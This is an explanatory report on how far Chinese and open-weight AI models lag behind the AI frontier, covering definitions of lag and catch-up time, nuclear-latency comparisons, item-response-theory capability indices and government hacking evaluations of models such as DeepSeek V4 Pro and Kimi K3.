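# How quickly actors behind the AI frontier could catch up, and how this is measured

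## What does it mean to catch up with the AI frontier?

The AI frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. A few American companies are at the frontier now. Other companies and governments have weaker models, or none, but could build stronger ones given time, chips, skilled people and access to what others have made. How much time they would need matters for several decisions. A government that restricts chip exports wants to know how much delay the restriction causes, and two governments that agree to limit AI development need to know how soon one of them could secretly resume and overtake the other.

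A *follower* is a firm or state whose best model is below the frontier. Developers keep some models private, so researchers who compare released models measure the distance to the *public frontier*, which may be lower than the true frontier.

### How developers build a frontier model

A general-purpose AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has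 broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

Post-training then refines the base model. The developer may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so nobody has to judge each attempt. Bengio and colleagues found that during 2025 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering. They judge that post-training needs fewer chips than pre-training but more labour.

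To catch up, a follower needs four inputs: compute (computing power), methods, data and people. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. A laboratory also needs *research compute* for experiments to decide which training run is worth doing. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important input in its policy essay *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. Anthropic favours export controls on chips, so it has a stake in that ranking. Still, compute can't spread the way methods do, through published papers or engineers who change jobs, because someone has to manufacture every chip. The inputs can partly substitute for one another. For example, better methods reduce the compute needed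 for a given capability, an effect researchers call *algorithmic progress*.

How a developer releases a model affects what followers can take from it. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model. Outsiders can use a *closed* model only through the developer's own interface, or not at all. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Followers can then use the model without getting the means to build the next one. The developer cannot recall the weights once others have copied them.

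*Distillation* means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. This often costs far less than developing the same skills from scratch, and the student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. Distillation, open weights, publications, staff moves and theft are all channels of *diffusion*, the spread of a leader's knowledge to its followers.

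### Capability gap, lag and catch-up time

People usually express the distance between leader and follower as a single number of months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, assumes that American models are around 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. A number like this is nearly always a lag, and readers easily take it for something else. Three quantities need separate names:

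- The **capability gap** is the difference between leader and follower in points on some scale of capability.
- The **lag** is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. It looks backward, and researchers can measure it from past test results.
- The **catch-up time** is how long the follower would need, starting now, to reach today's frontier. It looks forward, and researchers can only forecast it.

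On an invented scale, the leader's best model scored 100 on 1 January and 112 on 1 July, when the follower's best model scored 100. On 1 July, the capability gap is therefore 12 points and the lag is six months. If the follower now gains two points a month, as the leader did, it will reach 112 in six months, the same length of time as the lag. If it has fewer chips and gains one point a month, it will need twelve months. If it can study what the leader has released and gains three points a month, it will need four. The lag is six months in all three cases because it depends only on when the leader reached the follower's current score, and not on how fast the follower improves afterward.

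A follower's recent speed doesn't settle whether it could catch up, because some of that speed may come from learning from the leader's models. Such a follower can stay a steady distance behind for years, then slow down sharply when the leader stops producing anything new to learn from. *America First*, an essay on Chinese laboratories, argues that dependence on American models may let those laboratories keep up without enabling them to take the lead if American progress slows.

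In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) builds the same idea into a model of a leader and a follower. The follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, not estimates for any country. For both figures to hold in the model, diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the rest of the catch-up depends on the follower's own slower research. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but still starts six months behind, the catch-up time drops from 12 months to 4.4.

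Forecasts of when an actor will catch up also depend on the date from which the analyst counts. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, lagged by roughly five months. From trend lines, scaling01 also forecast that Moonshot would reach the level of Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in late December 2026, and that the Chinese frontier as a whole would reach it in March 2027. scaling01 counts from Mythos Preview's release in April, which gives about 8.6 and 11 months. These figures are in effect forecasts of a future lag. Counting from Kimi K3's announcement instead gives catch-up times in the sense defined above, of about five and just under eight months.

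### Latent capability, and what the nuclear comparison offers

Lag and capability gap are both based on what a follower has built, whereas *latent capability* is what it could build within a stated time and budget if it decided to. The two can differ a lot, because a follower may not be trying as hard as it could. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and want AI mainly as a practical technology for manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors. If that is right, the present Chinese lag partly reflects priorities, and a crash programme might shorten it.

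Political scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) defines nuclear latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its current technology if it chose to. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduces a dataset that counts a state as latent if it has at least one working plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium from spent fuel, since these plants produce the fissile material for a bomb. By that test, 31 countries acquired the capacity between 1939 and 2012, and only 10 of them built weapons. Japan, with its large civilian nuclear industry and stock of separated plutonium, is the usual example of a state that could build nuclear weapons but has not.

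Several lessons carry over to AI. Starting position matters a great deal. Sagan describes a 1977 study, led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, which estimated that states with fissile material would need one year to build a weapon, states with only a reactor four years, and states with no nuclear infrastructure at least six. Effort also matters. A 2006 study that Sagan reviews divided a first uranium weapons project into 196 tasks and estimated that it would take about five years as a crash programme and six and a half at a normal pace. Outside help was common too. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 27 of the 31 countries they studied had foreign help with at least one plant.

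Sagan also shows how such estimates go wrong. Some earlier datasets scored countries on inputs such as steel output, nitric acid production and car manufacturing, and did not treat fissile material as essential. One of them rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to the bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a weapon five years later. An AI ranking that adds up scores for researchers, data centres and national income could make the same mistake if a high score on one input can hide the absence of another. Sagan concludes that any general measure of nuclear latency is "likely to be a chimera", because states at the same technological threshold will take different lengths of time to build a bomb.

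Catching up in AI differs from acquiring a nuclear weapon in both the target and the ingredients. A state that builds even a crude nuclear weapon has reached a fixed target, while a developer that takes a year to reach today's AI frontier will then have a model that is a year out of date. Fissile material is also a fixed requirement and can't be copied, whereas an AI developer can copy weights, methods and training data at almost no cost. Compute is the closest equivalent to fissile material because it is physical, expensive and countable, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone halve that amount roughly every eight months.

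In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose a lower target for Europe than matching a frontier that keeps advancing. They call it "AI latency", the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly if a crisis cuts off access to the best foreign systems. To prepare, Europe would keep trained teams, shared computing and datasets ready, and would practise adapting open-weight models. They do not estimate how long the emergency build would take, so the paper does not provide a measure of latency.

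### Where followers start

**Well-funded firms in the leading country** can buy advanced chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, has about 550,000 current-generation AI chips in its Colossus 2 cluster, more than five times as many as the European Union plans for each of its AI "gigafactories". A new entrant of this kind mainly lacks the know-how that the leading laboratories have accumulated, and Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that money alone can buy it.

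**Chinese laboratories** such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have strong research teams, but American export controls limit their access to the best chips. *America First* credits them with techniques that American laboratories have since adopted. Even Anthropic, which stresses the democracies' lead in compute, describes their models as not far behind in quality.

**Middle powers with small programmes** are short of most of what they need to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Britain is strong in research, but a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as its Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws roughly 5 megawatts. They judge that a determined state can always build last year's model but cannot keep pace, because the cost of a frontier training run has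 grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They regard frontier training as entirely out of reach for states with little or no existing capability.

**Actors who only download models** include small states, companies, criminal groups and individuals. Their lag can be short, since it equals the lag of the best open-weight model they can run. Their latent capability is close to zero, since they would stop advancing as soon as others stopped releasing weights. They also need enough hardware to run what they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together to run Kimi K3, so many of these actors will have to rent chips or use a smaller model.

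### Which target the follower has to reach

"Catching up" may mean matching today's frontier, matching the frontier as it moves, or reaching one particular dangerous capability. If the leader in the invented example keeps gaining two points a month instead of stopping, the follower that gains one point a month still reaches 112, the July frontier, after twelve months. By then the leader is at 136 and the capability gap has doubled, so this follower never catches up with the moving frontier. The follower that gains three points a month passes the July frontier after four months and matches the leader after twelve.

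A dangerous capability may be well below the frontier. If it is at 103 on the same scale, even the slow follower reaches it in three months, no matter how far ahead the leader is by then. A government worried about a specific kind of attack may care only about that date. The nuclear comparison fits somewhat better here because the capability level is fixed, although the compute needed to reach it keeps falling.

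The answer then depends on which capability is measured. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. On a simulated corporate network that an attacker must cross in 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed the whole intrusion in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A harder test involved writing attacks against 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code runs, which is the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws, though the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An actor with Kimi K3's weights and enough chips to run them could thus already break into a weakly defended network some of the time.

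## How is the distance behind the frontier measured in months?

Kimi K3's hacking results are counts of tasks solved, which don't convert directly into months. Early US government comparisons reported only such counts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, and its duties include testing AI models from rival countries. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

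In December 2025 CAISI published a similar evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released a month earlier. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the two were almost level at 89.3% and 89.8%, and on one mathematics competition Kimi K2 Thinking was slightly ahead. Averaging the percentages would not settle how far behind Kimi K2 Thinking was, because a test that every strong model nearly completes can't reveal even a large difference between them.

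Tests also go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is the product of a particular era. A test that could distinguish between the models of 2023 is too easy to distinguish between those of 2026, and the older models would all score near zero on a test hard enough for the newer ones. Measuring a lag requires comparing models from different years, so analysts need a scale that does not depend on any one test.

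### Putting all models on one scale

Analysts usually collect results for many AI models on many benchmarks and fit a statistical model that gives each AI model a single score. They then plot the highest score any model had reached by each date and look up when that line first reached the follower's score.

For the second step they use *item response theory* (IRT), a method from educational and psychological testing. If students sit different exams, IRT can still place all of them on one scale of ability and all the questions on the same scale of difficulty. Here the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one parameter per task:

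p = σ(θ − δ)

In this formula, p is the probability that an AI model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if its capability is one unit higher, and to 88% if it is two units higher.

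Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models' results link the tests they took. A model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but if several models from 2025 took both the older and the newer tests, their results put the difficulties of both sets on the same scale.

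The formula also assumes that a stronger model's *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are higher by the same factor on every task, whether the task is a geometry problem or a break-in. This is because the odds equal e^(θ − δ), so the difficulty δ cancels out when two models are compared. With real models, that factor varies between tasks, so a single θ is an average over the tasks the tester chose and changes if the tester chooses others.

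### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI drew the trend over time using results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

CAISI expressed capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds of solving a task and 200 points mean roughly threefold odds. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. The same calculation for the other models gives the following:

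| Model | CAISI score | Odds relative to V4 Pro | Chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |

GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap OpenAI model. The 51-point gap between it and V4 Pro is within their combined margin of error (46 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 28 for V4 Pro). V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs.

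The raw percentages suggest a smaller gap than 14 to 1. On the hacking benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and V4 Pro 32%, an odds ratio of about five to one. On the three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. Percentages for a whole benchmark understate the difference because they include tasks that both models can do easily and tasks that neither can do. IRT gives most weight to the tasks in between, which are better evidence of which model is stronger.

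CAISI found a lag of about eight months by checking when the American trend line had reached V4 Pro's score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The figures in DeepSeek's own technical report imply a much shorter lag. On those tests, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI took precautions that make its figure more credible. It committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and two of the nine were *held-out* benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so developers cannot train on them. CAISI ran all the models with the same supporting software and the same limits on how much text they could process. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check that it was running the model properly. The six-month disagreement therefore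 comes mainly from the choice of tests rather than a faulty set-up.

CAISI is not a neutral party, though. When it published its 2025 results, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying they made clear that "American AI dominates". The measured lag also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight and divided that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. For the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took, this means the single hacking test and the single abstract reasoning test, two of its weakest results, each count for a fifth of the total, as much as all three mathematics competitions together. Equal weighting is reasonable, but a tester who cared mostly about mathematics could use the same data and find almost no lag.

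### How Epoch's index differs

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is the other widely used scale. Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, and according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* profile the index draws on over 45 benchmarks. It is also a form of IRT, with two main differences from CAISI's version. It treats a whole benchmark as one item and uses the model's overall score on it, where CAISI uses each task separately. It also has a second parameter for each benchmark, a slope α, so that the formula becomes

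p = σ(α(C − D))

where p is now the expected score, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near full marks over a short range of capability. On one with a shallow slope they rise gradually, so the same difference in capability produces a smaller difference in scores. CAISI's formula in effect gives every task the same slope.

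The numbers on such a scale are a convention, like degrees of temperature. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores all other models relative to those two. ECI points and CAISI points are therefore different units, and only the lags in months can be compared.

A model's score can also change when new results come in and Epoch AI refits the index. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in Epoch's October 2025 data and 140.6 in the data Epoch used in September 2026, though the model itself had not changed. That difference of almost six points is as much as the frontier now gains in five months. This is a reason for particular caution about the lags of very new models, which have few test results.

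### From points to months

A gap in points becomes a lag in months only through the speed of the frontier. Epoch AI measured that speed by fitting straight lines through the models that set a new record when they came out. Before *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the frontier rose by 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year. As an approximation:

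lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ frontier speed in points per year

A follower 7 points behind has a lag of 14 months if the frontier gains 6 points a year (12 × 7 ÷ 6 = 14), but only 6 months if the frontier gains 14 points a year. A shrinking lag therefore doesn't prove that the follower is narrowing the gap in points, because the frontier may have sped up. If the frontier speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year and the follower's lag stays at 6 months, the gap grows from 3 points to 7, even though the follower has sped up too.

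Kimi K3 illustrates the whole procedure. Epoch AI scores it at 157.3. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, the leading released model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. At 14 points a year, the 5.2-point gap equals 4.4 months. Looking up the date directly gives the same lag, because the first model to score at least 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March, 133 days before Kimi K3. Using the fitted straight line instead of the actual record-holders gives a date of about 10 February and a lag of 5.1 months, close to scaling01's estimate of roughly five.

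The uncertainty in the score is larger than these differences. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On the trend line, that corresponds to a lag of about three months at the top of the interval and more than seven at the bottom. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because an odd result on one benchmark can raise or lower several models' scores together without changing the distance between them. Even so, a difference of a few weeks between two published lags is too small to interpret.

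Another difficulty is that the frontier stays flat until someone releases a better model, and then jumps. The highest ECI score rose only from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October, before Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 in November. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, so it was eight and a half months behind when it came out. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days earlier, scores 151.0. That is above GPT-5 Pro, so its lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro and was only five months. The two models are 1.8 points apart, which the frontier covers in about a month and a half at its average speed, but their lags differ by three and a half months.

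Epoch's wider set of benchmarks gives almost the same lag for V4 Pro as CAISI's tests, which suggests that CAISI's eight-month estimate did not result from an unusual choice of tests. CAISI also concluded that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months, but this conclusion depends on which model represents China. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was probably slightly better, although the intervals around the two scores overlap.

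### Open against closed, and China against the United States

Epoch AI has published two series of average lags. One compares open-weight models with the best models of any kind. Epoch first made this comparison in October 2025 and repeated it for the first five months of 2026. The other compares Chinese with American models, using data up to December 2025.

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap | The follower counts as level if |
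|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models against the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 7 points | its score is not significantly lower |
| Open-weight models against the frontier | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points | it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled datasets |
| Chinese models against American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | not published | its score is within 1 point |

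The last column explains much of the difference between the rows. A follower almost never matches an old record exactly, so Epoch AI has to decide how close counts as catching up. For the 2026 figure, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and refitted the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher than an earlier record-holder in as few as one sample in twenty, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up. This rule favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The figures of four months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese models therefore do not show that Chinese models are further behind than open-weight models in general.

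The increase from three and a half months to four does not show that open-weight models are falling further behind. The 90% interval around the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed how it calculated the average. In 2025 it averaged the time between the two lines across levels of capability, whereas in 2026 it averaged the lag across every day of the period.

The 14-month maximum in the Chinese series dates from May 2024. Until then no Chinese model had reached the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The frontier advanced slowly in those years, so even a small gap in points amounted to many months. The seven-month average includes that period, so it is weak evidence of the distance in late 2026.

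Epoch found that its comparison of open and closed models closely resembles its comparison of Chinese and American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed. The lag of open-weight models applies to everyone who only downloads models, so a government worried about criminals with a downloaded model needs that figure. The lag of Chinese models indicates what laboratories in one country have managed to build and release, which a government needs to know when it designs export controls.

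The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag have differed before. In July 2024 the American company Meta released Llama 3.1-405B with open weights, and Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a few weeks the open-weight lag was zero, while the best Chinese model that Epoch AI lists from that time, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was 3.6 points below Llama. In the spring of 2026 the Chinese lag was slightly shorter than the open-weight lag for about a week, because the highest-scoring Chinese model on the index, Qwen 3.6 Plus, was available only through Alibaba's own interface. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would begin to grow at once, but the Chinese lag might not change.

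### The distance in December 2026

The most recent measurement, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses a third scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which also makes models from different years comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so open-weight models lagged by about three months. If a closed Chinese model scores higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese lag is shorter.

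The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon, which can buy chips without restriction, had published a weaker model than a Chinese company under export controls. Like the earlier figures, these are distances to the public frontier.

Three months is shorter than Epoch's averages, but much of the difference comes from timing. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had come out in the 29 days between. A lag drops when a follower releases a better model, then grows by one day each day until the next such release. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI when Moonshot announced it. By 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that two American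 models stood above Claude Fable 5.1's score of 166, Kimi K3's lag had grown to more than seven and a half months. Epoch's averages include all the days between releases, while a figure taken at or just after a launch measures the lag when it is near its lowest.

Lags can be compared more fairly over time if each is measured at the model's launch. Raschka found that Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. The latest lag is the shortest of the four, but only by a week, and the figures don't show a steady decline.

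The choice of index also affects these launch figures. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Using that date, Epoch's scores give a lag of 144 days, about seven weeks more than Raschka's figure of 95 days. The two indices put Kimi K3 between three and five months behind, and they don't support a much narrower estimate.

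Observers drew different conclusions from Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated that the model had cut the lag behind the frontier from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, noted that the model's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Both can be right, because a strong new release shortens the lag on the day it appears even if the follower is improving no faster than before. Only a series of releases above the old trend line would show that Chinese laboratories had sped up.

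All these figures also describe general capability, and particular skills can lag further. For example, the best open-weight model at hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

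## Why do the measured gaps differ so much?

There are at least five published estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest, 2.2 months, based on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a different index from the one Raschka used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks and at least seven months behind on a long one. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind, and Epoch AI's index put it eight and a half months behind.

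Estimates made in 2026 of the gap for open-weight models in general range from about two months to about ten. The testers of V4 Pro all had the same model, so their estimates differ because they chose different tests, compared it with different closed models and dates, and ran it in different ways.

### Public and private tests

A developer can train on a public benchmark, either deliberately or by failing to remove its questions from the training data. It can also build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. Both raise the score more than the underlying ability. If followers do this more than leaders, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is.

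In the spring of 2026, a group of analysts checked this on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. On each benchmark they set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each counted as a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such crossings, they estimated a current lag of 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around R1's release and had grown since.

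One reader asked how Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January 2026, could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a private test of abstract reasoning. The analysts replied that they credit an open model with every threshold it crosses before any other open model, even those that closed models crossed long before. Their figure is thus the average age of the gaps that open models close, which tends to be longer than the lag defined earlier.

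The reader also pointed out that many open models have no official score on the private tests. CAISI measured V4 Pro at 46% on ARC-AGI-2, but the analysts could not add that result directly because CAISI ran the test differently. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, compared with about 69% on the official ranking. The analysts agreed that an official score of around 40% for V4 Pro would add several crossings with a lag of only five months, and that such results could change their estimate.

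The analysts acknowledged other weaknesses:

- Outsiders who test Chinese models on private questions usually rent them from third-party hosts, to keep the questions secret. A faulty host can lower the scores.
- OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised the closed models' scores.
- The three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, where the lag was longest, are all private. The data can't show whether the secrecy or the subject made the difference.

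All three would make the private lag look longer, so 8 to 10 months is more likely too high than too low. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. Lambert (2026), who develops open models himself, reports in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* numerous complaints that Alibaba had tuned its Qwen 3.5 model to benchmarks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects the same of Kimi K3, though he co-founded Anthropic, whose models compete with it. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They also found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5, but users got better results from Opus. Both of those models come from leaders, so a high score that doesn't carry over to real work doesn't prove that a follower has trained to the test.

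### Some skills lag further than others

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, separates short hacking tasks from long ones. The short tasks are 70 exercises that each test a specific skill, and they range in difficulty from needing only a general technical background to needing ten years' experience in security. The long tasks take place on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack without help.

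Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. On the short tasks, at every level of difficulty, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's combined estimate of the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

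AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few. A model that stalls halfway may lack the skill for the next step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. The difference between four months and seven matters beyond security because the second problem would also affect long tasks in other fields.

An open model can lag less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

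Epoch AI's results show the opposite. Barry estimates, using a version of the ECI built from hacking tests, that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months, which is longer than Epoch's four-month average for general capability. Part of that difference may come from the lenient rule behind the four-month figure, since the stricter rule gives six months for general capability.

A test of a quite different skill gave a similar result. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which models reasoned about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At that average pace, a seven-month lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

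### The dispute over Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model beat every other model in its comparison except Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Results on several public benchmarks supported this. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of K3's hacking skills, in which it was far behind.

The main test was based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gave credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

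The size of the gap depends partly on how models are scored. Kimi K3 got 60% as far as the leaders on the simulated network and earned 42% as much partial credit on the browser flaws. But it never reached the highest milestone, which the best models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws. Counting only the flaws where a model reaches that milestone is the right way to measure a specific danger that begins at that level. It is a poor way to measure how far behind a model is, because a model just below the threshold and one far below it both score zero.

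The institutes called their results preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. As a result, Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on the browser test. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals are unlikely to explain its low scores.

The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one set of challenges, but it had no confirmed success on the company's hardest set. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain such an uneven profile.

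The two sides of this dispute were mostly measuring different things. Kimi K3 could be close to the leaders in programming and office work and still be well behind them in building attacks.

AISI had planned to retest Kimi K3 once its weights were public, but its follow-up covers the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, about four months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and five months before it published the weights. AISI concluded that the lag in hacking had broadly held since July. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

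### Releases and cycles

A lag is shortest just after a follower's release, so the measured gap depends on which days an analyst counts. yaroslavvb measures the lag only at its low points, the days on which an open-weight model beat all earlier open-weight models. Of 324 models, 23 did so.

Even these low points vary a lot. The longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 the following month, when the lag measured across the 17 benchmarks was shortest.

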